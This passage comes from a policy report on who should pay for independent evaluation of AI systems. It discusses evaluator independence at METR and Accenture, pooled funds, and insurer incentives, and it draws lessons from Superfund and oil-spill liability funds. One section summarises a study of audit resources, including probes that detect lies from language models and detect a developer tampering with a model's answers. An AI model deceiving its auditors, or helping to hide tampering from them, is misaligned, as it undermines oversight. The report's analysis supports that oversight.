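- Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including funding that they can rely on after an unflattering result.
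- They should have the same access as the developer's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

*An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which Anthropic published a month later, sets a looser test, requiring that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it probably passes the test of financial dependence, but it fails the letter's test on any ordinary reading because its other business with Anthropic is significant.

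Some of the signatories have an interest in the stricter rule. They include the heads of Transluce, FAR.AI and Vals AI, which also evaluate AI systems, and a ban on other commercial business would exclude many of the big consultancies that compete with them. The rule is still good, for the reason Congress had after Enron, but it shrinks an already small supply of evaluators, perhaps leaving too few for each developer to have several.

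### Whether donations make an evaluator independent

METR meets the letter's conditions on money better than Accenture does, but critics have reasons to doubt that donations keep an evaluator independent of the industry. Much philanthropic money for AI safety comes from people whose wealth depends partly on AI companies. For example, METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. A harsh evaluation could reduce a developer's value, and with it the wealth of any donor who owns part of the company.

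METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, conceded that the organisation was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". The examples included free model access and METR's willingness to take donations from individual employees of AI companies, provided that they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR has since stopped accepting donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction.

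A donor who wanted a lenient report would be unlikely to pay people to look for dangers. METR also has many donors, which makes it harder for any one of them to threaten it, and it discloses the terms on which it works. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) told readers in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review. Disclosure can't rule out bias, but it lets readers take the developer's influence into account.

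The free tokens are harder to defend. A developer that wanted to punish METR could withdraw them, and METR would have to raise more money or do less research. The tokens probably also cost the developer less than METR would have to pay for them. METR could remove this worry by buying its own computing, or donors could earmark money for it.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluations do little good unless regulation requires audits and requires action when the results are alarming. It found no such requirements in place, and complained that evaluators' incentives sometimes led them to side with AI companies against such regulation. That is partly out of date, because Illinois has since made audits compulsory. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, including individual staff of METR and SecureBio, also want their conditions codified and enforced, which doesn't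 look like siding with the companies, though binding rules would also bring evaluators more work. The point about acting on results has held up better. In Gujarat, honest audits reduced pollution mainly at plants that the regulator was prepared to punish.

Donors may also influence what evaluators study, even if they don't make evaluators more lenient. Kalkar and colleagues complain that independent evaluation is shifting towards frontier companies and catastrophic risks, and want it to cover everyday uses such as an AI tutor in a school. A donor worried about human extinction has little reason to pay for a test of the tutor. The problem is mainly that any small group of donors will fund a limited range of work.

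### Access, data and computing

Evaluators can't always raise enough money to hire the staff they need. METR's founder wrote that fundraising constrained its recruitment because AI companies offered such high pay. Evaluators also need access to the model, which only the developer can give.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far one resource can replace another. They simulated an auditor with a small neural network called a probe. The probe receives whatever the auditor can see of a model and estimates something about it, such as whether a reply is a lie. They varied three resources:

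- Access began with only the model's answers, then added the raw scores behind them, and finally the activity of the model's inner layers.
- Data meant the number of queries that the auditor could put to the model.
- Compute meant the number of parameters in the probe, from 500 up to 200,000. It was not a sum of money.

For each combination of resources, the researchers recorded the best performance of any probe design they tried. They then looked for combinations that performed equally well. If 100 queries without inner access gave the same error as 40 queries with it, for instance, the auditor could give up that access in return for 60 more queries. The results differed by task:

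| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | Data and compute |
| Detect when a developer has swapped the model's answer for its response to another input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access, especially to the early layers |
| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one inner layer; more data and compute helped modestly |

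A larger probe helped with kinds of lies that were not in its training data, but more access did not always help.

These results matter for funding because a fund can buy queries and computing but not access that a developer refuses to sell. An outsider with enough money might be able to check a model for discrimination without seeing its inner layers. Money is a poor substitute for access when the evaluator suspects the developer is tampering with the answers, which is also when the developer has the most reason to refuse. The experiments used small classifiers and open models well below the frontier, and Goyal and colleagues note that better audit methods might achieve more with the same resources. The exact trade-offs will therefore probably change, but a law that makes developers pay for evaluation should also make them grant access.

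METR's work at Anthropic shows how much control a developer can have over an evaluation without paying for it. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic did not veto or redact the review, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That month, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR then examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

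METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and could tell readers whether its findings depended on redacted material. An evaluator with deeper access learns more secrets that it can't publish, so readers have to take more of its conclusions on trust. An evaluator's finances therefore matter more when it is embedded, although METR's finances did not cause these redactions.

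### Who will pay under the American rules

American politicians have moved quickly to require or encourage outside evaluation. The rules that Kalkar and colleagues survey mostly concern "independent verification organisations", licensed bodies of experts who would check AI systems against set criteria. A legal duty to undergo an audit normally brings the bill with it, unless legislators provide another source of money. The table shows who will probably pay on that basis:

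| Rule | What it asks of developers | Who will probably choose the evaluator | Who will probably pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, in law since July 2026 | A yearly outside audit of catastrophic risk from 2028, for large frontier developers | The developer | The developer |
| California SB 813, passed in September 2026 | Nothing compulsory; the state designates qualified evaluators | Whoever wants an evaluation | Whoever orders it |
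| Federal FRONTIER AI Act, proposed in July 2026 | An assessment every six months, for large frontier developers | The developer, from evaluators licensed through the Department of Commerce | The developer |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Hiring an external auditor by 31 December 2026, voluntarily | The developer | The developer |

Connecticut's pilot programme lets the state select up to five organisations to assess AI systems against standards the state sets. This takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer, though only on a small scale.

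Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to the dates in the White House accord with the administration's AI task force in early December. By the end of that month, each company is also to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

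A company can keep its promise about the auditor by signing a contract, since the auditor has no deadline to finish. Anthropic has presumably already kept its promise by hiring Accenture. The others have about four weeks to find an auditor in a field with few specialists. That shortage might make evaluators slightly more willing to risk upsetting a client, because they could quickly find another. It might equally lead developers to hire general consultancies that already sell them other services.

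How often evaluators check a model also affects the cost. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version examined, and cite an average of about two months between releases at leading developers. At that rate, a yearly audit of only the current model would cover about one release in six, and an audit every six months about one in three. Checking every release would cost more, although evaluators could reuse much of their earlier work.

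### A compulsory pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues want legislation that makes developers pay into a pooled fund in advance and doesn't let them choose their evaluator. They argue that developers should pay because developers create the risk, profit from it and know most about it. Companies that use AI built by others would join the pool later.

Three bodies would divide the work. An oversight body would decide which organisations qualify as evaluators and inspect the quality of their work. A fund administrator within the oversight body would collect the fees and select, assign and pay the evaluators. Its governance would be separate from the oversight body's and would exclude both developers and evaluators. A publicly accountable body would approve the administrator's budget and fees.

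The fees would depend on the expected amount of work, including how complex a model is and whether it has changed materially, with a sliding scale for companies of different sizes. The administrator would divide the money among five accounts:

1. Core verification pays for the evaluations themselves.
2. A protected reserve pays for repeating evaluations, retesting models and responding to incidents. Neither the developers nor the original evaluators can veto this work.
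3. Shared methods and new entrants covers open, time-limited grants for training, for testing evaluators' skills and for methods that others can reuse.
4. Public reporting pays for compiling and publishing combined findings.
5. Administration and oversight covers the evaluator registry, security, financial audits and appeals.

The reserve may be the most valuable of these. Like the back-checks in Gujarat, it would give evaluators a reason to be careful. It would also stop a developer from exhausting the budget by disputing the first evaluation.

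Evaluators would bid for an assignment by submitting a work plan. A committee would first reject plans with inadequate methods, security or expertise, and only then compare prices. It could rotate assignments among qualified evaluators. A developer could object to an evaluator for having a documented conflict of interest or lacking a relevant qualification, but not because it expected the evaluator to be strict. The administrator would pay at agreed milestones without seeing the findings. Evaluators would not earn more for a favourable result or for finding extra failures.

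If fees are based on workload, and a material change to a model triggers a new fee as well as a new evaluation, a developer has two reasons to call the change minor. Basing the fee on revenue would leave only the evaluation as a reason. If frontier developers earned $100 billion a year, as in the earlier levy example, a fee of 0.4 per cent would raise $400 million, which is the average yearly amount that Anthropic and Accenture together expect to spend.

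The fund would also need protection from the government. One of Kalkar and colleagues' models is the PCAOB, which oversees company auditors, but the SEC cut the PCAOB's fee for 2026. An administration that disliked strict AI evaluations could cut this fund's fee too. A minimum fee set in law, which only legislators could lower, would make that harder.

Kalkar and Chowdhury both work at Humane Intelligence, a company in the evaluation field, so the proposal could benefit their employer. The rules on who receives the money therefore deserve scrutiny, especially for the grants to new entrants. Those rules address the potential conflict of interest by keeping applicants out of decisions about awards.

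They borrow an idea from British financial regulation for extra checks on a particular system. The Financial Conduct Authority can order a bank or other regulated firm to undergo a review by a "skilled person". Either the authority or the firm appoints the reviewer, but the firm always pays. An AI regulator with this power could order a review without waiting for the next scheduled evaluation, but it should always appoint the reviewer itself.

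### An opt-in clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. Industry fees would help finance it, as with the pooled fund, but developers would opt in. The government would directly oversee the auditing firms.

An opt-in scheme is easier to get through Congress, and it could start while legislators argue about a compulsory one. But developers with the most to hide are the least likely to join. The others might then refuse to pay too, as players often did in Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment.

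Under some conditions, every developer could join a voluntary evaluation scheme because staying out would look bad. For example, if five developers know how safe their models are and their customers do not, the safest developer joins to prove it. Customers then assume that the other four are less safe on average, which gives the next safest a reason to join, and so on down to the last. This works only if customers notice who has joined and care about the result. A government could strengthen the effect by buying AI only from developers that take part.

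Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes another pooled fund. It would be managed independently, partly because competition regulators may be suspicious when rivals pool money and make decisions together. The plan's precedent is the AI Safety Fund, which the Meridian Institute ran at first. That fund is a reasonable precedent for independent management, but it was small and seems to be winding down, which is discouraging for the funding.

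### Insurers and business customers

An insurer that covers a developer's accidents has good reason to want an accurate evaluation of the risk. It will lose money on claims if its estimate is too low, or lose the customer to a cheaper rival if it is too high. The insurer can choose the evaluator itself and pass the cost on in the premium. This is a form of "beneficiary pays" in which the payer benefits from accuracy.

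But an insurer cares only about losses it has agreed to cover. Suppose its policy pays up to $100 million, and an evaluation would reduce the chance of a full claim from 3 to 2 per cent. The evaluation would save the insurer $1 million on average, so the insurer would pay no more than that for it. If the same accident would do $10 billion of damage, the evaluation is worth $100 million to society. Insurers are therefore likely to pay for too little evaluation of the largest risks. A rich developer could also refuse the evaluation and go uninsured, unless the law required insurance.

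Business customers, such as banks and hospitals, also want accurate information, but they have the same free-rider problem that bond investors had. If an evaluation costs $2 million and is worth $5,000 to each of 1,000 customers, they should share the cost, but no single customer would pay for it. A trade association could collect the money, though it would still need the developer's permission to look inside the model.

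Customers are more likely to require an evaluation before they buy, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend. This could put pressure on a developer, because it would lose sales if it refused. The developer would then usually hire the evaluator and show every customer the same report, which creates the same conflict of interest as when bond issuers pay for their own ratings. Customers could reduce this conflict by accepting reports only from evaluators that a separate body had assigned.

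### When one developer refuses

The arrangements differ most in what happens when a developer doesn't want to take part:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can cut the money | If one developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with the developer | The developer | The developer | There is no evaluation |
| Donations, as at METR | The evaluator offers and the developer accepts | Donors; developers can withdraw free tokens | The evaluator can test only what is public |
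| Government testers | The government | Ministers or legislators | Testers need a legal power to insist |
| Compulsory pooled fund | The fund administrator | The body that approves its budget, or legislators | The developer still owes the fee and faces legal action |
| Opt-in clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that leave, or the government | It pays nothing and goes unchecked |
| Insurers | The insurer | The insurer | It loses its cover or pays more |
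| Business customers | Customers, or the developer if they only ask for a report | Customers | It loses some sales |

A compulsory fund works best against developers that refuse to pay, but a developer could pay promptly and still withhold its records. Kalkar and colleagues would let an arbitrator make binding decisions about access. They would also let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer could not pass by withholding information. That finding would have little effect unless a regulator, insurer or customer treated it as a failure.

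A foreign developer that gives its model away would be harder to charge, since it may have no American office or revenue. An American fund could still pay to evaluate the model, because anyone can download its weights, but the other developers would have to cover the cost. They might object to paying for a competitor's evaluation, although they would benefit if it exposed a flaw their own models shared.

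American states have separately adopted parts of a better system. Illinois will require audits, while California will designate qualified evaluators without requiring anyone to use them. A state that did both, charged each developer a fixed fee and assigned evaluators to developers would have most of what worked in Gujarat. It would still need to pay someone to repeat a sample of the evaluations, a practice Gujarat let lapse.

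## Cleaning up toxic waste under Superfund

Buried chemicals may be discovered decades after a company dumped them, when the company has closed and its records are gone, whereas evaluators check an AI model while its developer is still in business and easy to find. In the late 1970s, Americans learned of severe contamination at Love Canal in New York and Times Beach in Missouri. Congress responded in December 1980 with the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, known as Superfund, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers. The law makes companies pay for pollution that predates it, and it originally taxed industry to help fund the cleanup of sites where nobody could be made to pay.

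### Who has to pay

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Environmental Remediation Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* (2025) lists four kinds of responsible party:

- whoever owns or operates the site now
- whoever owned or operated it when the dumping took place
- anyone who arranged for the disposal of the waste, usually the company that produced it
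- transporters who chose the site

Their liability is strict, so a company must pay even if it was careful and broke no rule. It is retroactive, covering waste that companies dumped before 1980. It is also joint and several, so EPA can make any one party pay for the whole cleanup. That party can sue the others for a contribution, and a judge divides the cost according to what seems fair.

The government need only show that waste of the same type as a company's was at the site, as EPA explains, without tracing the leak to that company's barrels. Without that rule, few companies would pay, because chemicals mix in the ground and old dumps kept poor records. A company can escape joint liability by producing evidence that its waste could not have contributed to the contamination.

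This broad liability soon worried people Congress did not want to discourage. Contractors feared that cleaning up a site would make them liable as its operators. Banks feared having to pay for cleanup when they foreclosed on a contaminated property, and scrap dealers feared having to pay for pollution from the plants that recycled their metal. Congress protected contractors in 1986, lenders in 1996 and recyclers in 1999. In 2002 it also exempted most parties that had sent a listed site less than 110 gallons of liquid or 200 pounds of solids. A similar law for AI would need to protect the people who investigate and contain a dangerous model, or they might refuse to do the work.

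### Cleaning first and recovering later

EPA usually tries to negotiate with the responsible parties. If that fails, it can order them to clean up the site. A company that refuses risks fines of up to $25,000 a day under the statute, and damages of up to three times what the government then spends on the cleanup. A company that obeys and later proves it was not liable can get its money back from the Superfund trust fund.

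EPA can also pay for the cleanup from the trust fund and sue afterwards. For a long-term cleanup, it must sue within six years of the start of construction. This protects the neighbours, who don't have to wait for a court to decide who was to blame. The trust fund also covers the orphan share, the part of the bill owed by parties who are bankrupt or can't be found.

Suppose a dump needs a $30 million cleanup. That is a realistic figure, since EPA expected an average of $31 million for sites in progress in the early 1990s, according to Dixon, Drezner and Hammitt (1993), in *Private-Sector Cleanup Expenditures and Transaction Costs at 18 Superfund Sites*. Alder, a company that is still profitable, sent 20 per cent of the waste. Birch sent 50 per cent and has gone bankrupt, leaving $1 million for the cleanup. Nobody knows who sent the other 30 per cent. The bill depends on the rule:

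| Rule | Alder pays | Birch's estate pays | The trust fund pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each party pays only for its own waste | $6m | $1m | $23m |
| Joint and several liability | $29m | $1m | $0 |
| A settlement that splits the missing $23m equally | $17.5m | $1m | $11.5m |

Under joint and several liability, Alder pays almost five times its share. This is hard to defend on the principle that polluters should pay, since $23 million of Alder's bill is for other companies' pollution. The argument for charging Alder anyway is that it at least profited from using the dump, while the general taxpayer had nothing to do with it.

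The rule also gives Alder a strong reason to look for the unknown polluter, and EPA doesn't have to pay for the search. If Alder finds a company that can pay, and a judge divides the $29 million by volume of waste, Alder's bill falls to $11.6 million. But Alder also has a reason to hire lawyers, because it would save $23 million if it could show that its waste was separable from the rest. Even a 10 per cent chance of success would justify spending up to $2.3 million on the attempt.

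### Taxes for the orphan share

Three industry taxes originally provided most of the trust fund's revenue. By the time they expired, oil companies paid 9.7 cents a barrel and chemical makers paid between 22 cents and $4.87 a ton, depending on the chemical. Companies in general paid 0.12 per cent of taxable income above $2 million, calculated under special rules. The Congressional Research Service notes that some people saw the taxes as insurance for the public against polluters going bankrupt.

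Like Britain's gambling levy, the taxes charged a company for the business it was in, regardless of the harm it had done. A chemical maker that had never polluted a site paid the same rate as one that had polluted ten. Oil companies had a further objection, because Superfund generally excludes oil spills, which have a separate fund. These objections are fair if the tax is a penalty but weaker if it is insurance, since homeowners pay for fire insurance even if they never have a fire.

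Congress let all three taxes expire on 31 December 1995. The money left in the trust fund lasted for a while, and then general taxes covered most of the cost, but Congress didn't maintain the level of spending. *Superfund* (2015), by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that annual appropriations fell from about $2 billion to $1.1 billion between 1999 and 2013, after adjusting for inflation. EPA's spending on long-term cleanup at sites not owned by the federal government fell from about $0.7 billion to $0.4 billion.

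Cleanup also slowed. The campaign group CHEJ, drawing on the same audit, reports that EPA finished construction at 80 sites a year in 1999 and 2000 but at only 13 in 2013. This 84 per cent fall is about twice the fall in cleanup spending, so lower spending can't be the whole explanation. The remaining sites were probably harder to clean up. In its 2025 testimony, GAO listed technical complexity, newly discovered contaminants, a lack of funds and a lack of parties to charge among the causes of delay.

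### The taxes return, below forecast

Congress revived two of the taxes. The chemical tax returned in July 2022 at double the old rates and will expire at the end of 2031. The oil tax returned in January 2023 and rises with inflation. It is 18 cents a barrel in 2026 and has no expiry date, according to KPMG's *“Oil spill tax” imposed under section 4611 expired on December 31, 2025* (2026). Congress also provided a one-time $3.5 billion, which let EPA fund every site in its backlog.

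EPA spends each year's tax receipts in the following fiscal year, which starts in October. The figures below come from Bogardus and Borst (2024), in *Superfund tax shortfall*, and from EPA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2026):

| Fiscal year in which EPA can spend the money | Forecast | Received |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.5bn | $1.2bn |
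| 2025 | nearly $2.2bn | $1.46bn |
| 2026 | $1.59bn | $1.61bn |
| 2027 | $1.71bn | Not yet certified when EPA published its budget |

Most of the first shortfall came from chemicals, which brought in $473 million of an expected $1.7 billion, while oil brought in $732 million of an expected $858 million. The chemical tax is harder to assess than a tax on barrels of oil because it also covers imported products according to what went into them, and companies complained that the tax authorities had not finished writing the rules. One trade group suggested that importers might have dropped some products to avoid the trouble. The Treasury said its estimates would improve with experience, and by the third year they had. An AI levy on something unfamiliar, such as the tokens in the House bill of 2026, would probably also fall short of estimates at first, so it would be unwise to promise the first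 year's money to anyone in advance.

The new taxes have partly replaced money from general taxpayers. Bogardus and Borst report that Congress appropriated $538 million for Superfund in 2024, relying on the taxes to absorb much of a nearly $1 billion cut to EPA. The appropriation fell to $283 million in 2026. Tax receipts rose by about $400 million over those two years, and nearly two-thirds of that increase offset the $255 million fall in the appropriation. The two sources together still came to about $1.9 billion in 2026, compared with a budget below $1.2 billion in five of the years between 2008 and 2021.

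The trust fund is not short of cash now. OpenOMB's *Hazardous Substance Superfund*, a record of what the White House budget office has released for spending, shows $8.1 billion available for fiscal 2026. About $5.3 billion of that was left over from earlier years, including $1.2 billion of unspent tax receipts.

But EPA can't move all this money to the sites that need it most. When a company settles, its payment usually goes into a special account for that site. These accounts held $3.7 billion at the end of September 2025, with 71 per cent of it in the largest 5 per cent of accounts. More than half of the 1,343 sites on EPA's priority list had no such money. Reserving a polluter's payment for the damage it did is fair, but it leaves the orphan sites dependent on the taxes.

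The oil tax has no expiry date, but it may not last. BillTrack50's *Pay Less at the Pump Act of 2026* (2026) summarises a Senate bill from February 2026 that would end the tax. The fund would then lose more than half of its tax income. A barrel holds 42 gallons, so the tax of 18 cents a barrel is less than half a cent a gallon, and drivers would hardly notice the saving.

### The cost of finding someone to blame

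The liability rules have saved taxpayers a great deal of money. Companies connected to the sites have carried out most of the cleanups, usually estimated at about 70 per cent, according to a history by Judy and Probst quoted in Legal Planet's *Toxic Chemicals (3)* (2010). But those companies also spent heavily on disputes over who should pay.

In the early 1990s RAND, an American research organisation, measured how much Superfund spending went to investigating and cleaning up sites and how much went to "transaction costs", which are mainly the costs of assigning liability. The first study, *Superfund and Transaction Costs* (Acton, Dixon and colleagues, 1992), covered insurers and very large industrial firms. Dixon and colleagues then surveyed 108 smaller firms at 18 sites.

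| Who spent the money | Period | Share that went on transaction costs |
|---|---|---|
| Four insurers | 1986–89 | 88% |
| Five firms with revenue above $20bn | 1984–89 | 19% |
| Firms with revenue of $1bn–20bn | 1981–91 | 19% |
| Firms with revenue of $100m–1bn | 1981–91 | 15% |
| Firms with revenue below $100m | 1981–91 | 60% |
| All private companies at the 18 sites (estimate) | 1981–91 | 32% |

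Small firms did badly mainly because they had usually sent little waste. Part of the cost of a dispute is fixed, since a lawyer has to read the same documents for a client who owes $20,000 as for one who owes $20 million. Dixon and colleagues found that a firm's share of the waste explained its transaction costs much better than the firm's size did.

The insurers' figure is so high partly because it includes claims still in dispute. Companies claimed their cleanup costs under general liability policies, and insurers replied that those policies did not cover old waste sites. An insurer in the middle of such a dispute has paid its lawyers but not the claim. Even among claims that the insurers had closed, transaction costs were 69 per cent of the insurers' spending.

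In *Fixing Superfund*, Dixon (1994) combined the results for companies and insurers and estimated that the private sector had spent roughly $11.3 billion at Superfund sites by the end of 1991, with 36 per cent (about $4 billion) going on transaction costs. Dixon expected the final share to be lower, between 23 and 31 per cent, because most of the arguing comes early. At the 18 sites, transaction costs made up about half of companies' spending before the first full investigation, but only a fifth once cleanup had begun. All these estimates are rough, and the 32 per cent in the table could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 44 per cent.

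GAO's *Superfund* (2009) reported that litigation had declined, and Legal Planet notes that in most cases EPA now files, the parties have already negotiated a settlement. Companies and judges presumably learned what to expect. An AI liability law would go through the same expensive early years, with fewer precedents.

Paying for everything from taxes would avoid these disputes, but taxes also have costs. Dixon's final estimate is that a $30 million cleanup comes with $9–13 million in transaction costs. If raising a dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 25 cents, paying for the same cleanup with public money would add $7.5 million. Liability therefore looks somewhat more expensive, and the difference is justified only if liability is fairer or makes companies more careful.

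Superfund liability probably does make companies more careful. Dixon and colleagues point out, however, that liability for future dumping is enough to do that, and charging for waste from the 1950s can't change what anyone did then. The best argument for retroactive liability is that it warns companies not to rely on a harmful practice just because it is still legal. That matters for AI, where the rules are likely to lag behind the hazards. But companies can respond to the warning only if they believe legislators will impose retroactive liability again.

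### Whether the cleanups were worth the money

Two well-known studies of the benefits seem to disagree, although the economist Michael Greenstone worked on both. *Does Hazardous Waste Matter?* (2008), which he wrote with Justin Gallagher, looked at house prices. In 1982 EPA had scored 690 sites for danger. Congress wanted at least 400 on the priority list, so EPA set the passing score so that 400 sites qualified. The other 290 made a good comparison group because they had missed the list partly due to an arbitrary cut-off.

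By 2000, homes near the listed sites had gained little or no value compared with homes near the others. Rents, the housing supply and the kinds of people living nearby had hardly changed either. Greenstone and Gallagher concluded that the local benefits were probably well below the average cleanup cost of $43 million.

Janet Currie, Greenstone and Enrico Moretti studied babies instead, in *Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health* (2011). They used birth records from five large states for 1989 to 2003 to compare mothers living within 2 kilometres of a site with mothers living 2 to 5 kilometres away, before and after a cleanup. Living close to a site before its cleanup was associated with a 20 to 25 per cent higher risk of congenital anomalies.

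House prices can reflect a health risk only if buyers know about it. Buyers can see the traffic and look up the school, but they are unlikely to know the local rate of birth defects. EPA's listing may also have frightened buyers who had never heard of the dump, which would have offset some of the price gain from the cleanup.

The studies also measured different places and times. Greenstone and Gallagher relied largely on typical home prices across whole census tracts, which can hide a gain on the few streets beside a site. In a later study, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Christopher Timmins found that prices rose after cleanup, most for the cheapest homes in a tract, which tend to be nearest the site. Cleanups were also slow, so by 2000 some listed sites had little finished work for buyers to notice. The infant study compared births before and after the cleanup itself.

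Both results could be right. Suppose 200 babies a year are born near a site, and 3 per cent of them would have a congenital anomaly even if the site were clean. A 25 per cent increase in risk adds 1.5 cases a year, or 30 over 20 years. A $43 million cleanup would then cost about $1.4 million for each case it prevents, before counting any other benefit. Many people would think that worth paying, even if the cleanup didn't raise house prices. At a site with 20 births a year nearby, the cost would be $14 million a case, and the money could probably do more good elsewhere.

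Some cleanups were therefore probably well worth their cost and others were not, but we can't tell from either study how many were. The liability system did little to distinguish between them, because it is designed to find somebody to pay for a cleanup once EPA has decided on one. Companies have an incentive to object that a remedy is too expensive whether or not it is.

### Sending the climate bill to oil companies

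In 2024 Vermont and New York applied the Superfund idea to climate change. Their laws charge large fossil fuel producers for projects that help the states adapt to a warmer climate, such as flood defences. Under Vermont's law, the state treasurer must work out what emissions since 1995 have cost the state. New York's law sets the total in advance, at $75 billion over 25 years, to come from producers and refiners linked to emissions between 2000 and 2024 (Jones 2026, *Climate Superfund Ruling Limits New York Law*). That is $3 billion a year, nearly twice what the two federal Superfund taxes raise nationwide.

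Both states kept strict and retroactive liability but charge each company according to its share of the emissions. This formula should avoid much of the arguing that RAND measured, since nobody has to trace particular damage to a particular company's emissions. It is still debatable who the polluter is, because the companies extracted and refined the fuel but drivers and power stations burned most of it. The states chose the producers because there are few of them and they have money, which is much the same reason the EU chose drug makers to pay for sewage treatment.

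The companies have not had to pay New York anything. On 31 August 2026, federal judge Brenda Sannes struck down the law in a case brought by 22 Republican state attorneys general and industry groups including the US Chamber of Commerce (The Jerusalem Post, *New York cannot enforce law demanding companies pay climate change superfund*). On 23 September, a second judge, P. Kevin Castel, ruled for the federal government in a separate case and permanently barred New York from enforcing the law. He found that it conflicted with the Clean Air Act and intruded on the federal government's power over foreign affairs (Jones, 2026, *Climate Superfund law Faces Federal Setback*). The state had planned to send payment notices by June 2028.

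Neither judge's decision binds the federal court in Vermont, where industry groups and the federal government have also sued. But the same appeals court covers New York and Vermont, so an appellate ruling on New York's law could decide whether Vermont's survives. The Supreme Court may also intervene. It was preparing to hear a major climate case when Sannes ruled, according to *Federal Judge Strikes Down New York’s Climate Change Superfund Law* (Dalban, 2026). Brown (2026) writes in *Judge blocks NY ‘climate Superfund’ law in closely watched case* that the decision against New York's law could make other states considering similar laws, including Connecticut, hesitate.

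New York lost because it was charging for emissions all over the world, which the courts regarded as a federal matter. They did not dispute that climate change costs New York money. American states that want AI developers to pay for safety could face a similar objection if they charged for worldwide harm. A charge for evaluating the models that companies sell within the state would be easier to defend in court, at least until Congress passes a law against it.

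## Response funds for oil spills and nuclear accidents

Superfund had to find money for waste that companies had dumped decades earlier, and many of its cleanups have been slow. Oil spills and nuclear accidents are easier to prepare for, because everyone knows which industries may cause them. Governments have settled in advance who will pay:

| Accident | Who pays first | Who pays next | When the wider industry pays |
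|---|---|---|---|
| Oil spill in the United States | The spiller, usually up to a cap | A federal trust fund | Before the accident, through a charge on each barrel |
| Tanker spill in 123 other countries | The shipowner, up to a limit | Companies that receive oil by sea | Mostly after the accident |
| American nuclear accident | The plant's private insurer | The operators of all large reactors | After the accident |

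### The American oil spill fund

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. The Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025) explains that the act requires the company responsible for a spill to pay for the cleanup, for damage to natural resources, and for economic losses such as a fishing crew's missing income. The company's only defences are an act of God, an act of war and, in some cases, somebody else's conduct.

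The act caps what most spillers owe. A company loses the cap if it caused the spill through gross negligence, wilful misconduct or breach of a federal safety rule, or if it failed to report the spill or cooperate with the cleanup. Otherwise, it can reclaim anything it spends above the cap from the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund. For example, if a ship's cap is $20 million and its owner spends $50 million, the fund owes the owner $30 million.

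The fund also pays when the spiller can't or won't. The Coast Guard, which administers it, can start a cleanup at once and recover the cost later. OpenOMB's *Oil Spill Recovery* records one such advance, for the cleanup after an explosion at Smitty's Supply in August 2025. But only $150 million a year is available without a new vote in Congress, and the fund can spend no more than $1.5 billion on any one spill.

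Most of the money for oil spills came from a charge on crude oil and imported petroleum products. According to the trade association NEFI, refiners and importers paid the charge, and any effect on prices reached other fuel sellers through them. The charge began at 5 cents a barrel in 1990 and reached 9 cents in 2017. Congress let it lapse from 1995 to 2006, for 2019, and again on 31 December 2025. The IRS now collects only the Superfund tax on each barrel and nothing for oil spills.

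The fund can operate for a while without the charge. Its balance grew from $485 million in 2006 to $9.6 billion in September 2024, and it earned $362 million in interest that year, more than it had recently been spending. Some environmental groups still want the charge reinstated. Flow Water Advocates' *Congress must reinstate the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund (OSLTF)* argues that the Great Lakes may need the money if Line 5, an oil pipeline there, fails. The fund already has enough for ordinary spills, so the case for the charge depends on how large a disaster Congress wants the fund to cover.

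The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 shows roughly how high the costs of an oil spill can run. The well released more than 100 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, and the responsible companies paid about $67 billion in 2018 dollars, most of it from BP. Anadarko, which owned a quarter of the well, paid BP $4 billion in a settlement, and Transocean, which owned the rig, paid $1.4 billion in penalties. Liability for damages from an offshore well was then capped at $75 million, excluding cleanup costs, but BP agreed to waive the cap.

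The polluter paid because it was one of the richest companies in the world. If a company worth $5 billion had caused the same spill, its entire value plus the $1.5 billion that the fund can now spend per spill would have covered about a tenth of the bill. Congress set the limit so that one disaster could not empty the fund, but the limit also makes the fund least adequate when a small company causes a very large spill.

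The charge also had a gap. In 2011 the IRS concluded that it did not apply to crude oil from oil sands, although the fund must cover spills of oil "of any kind". Producers of that oil therefore had the fund's protection without paying into it. A levy on AI companies could develop the same gap if the tax law defined an AI model more narrowly than the law on responding to accidents.

### Tanker spills in other countries

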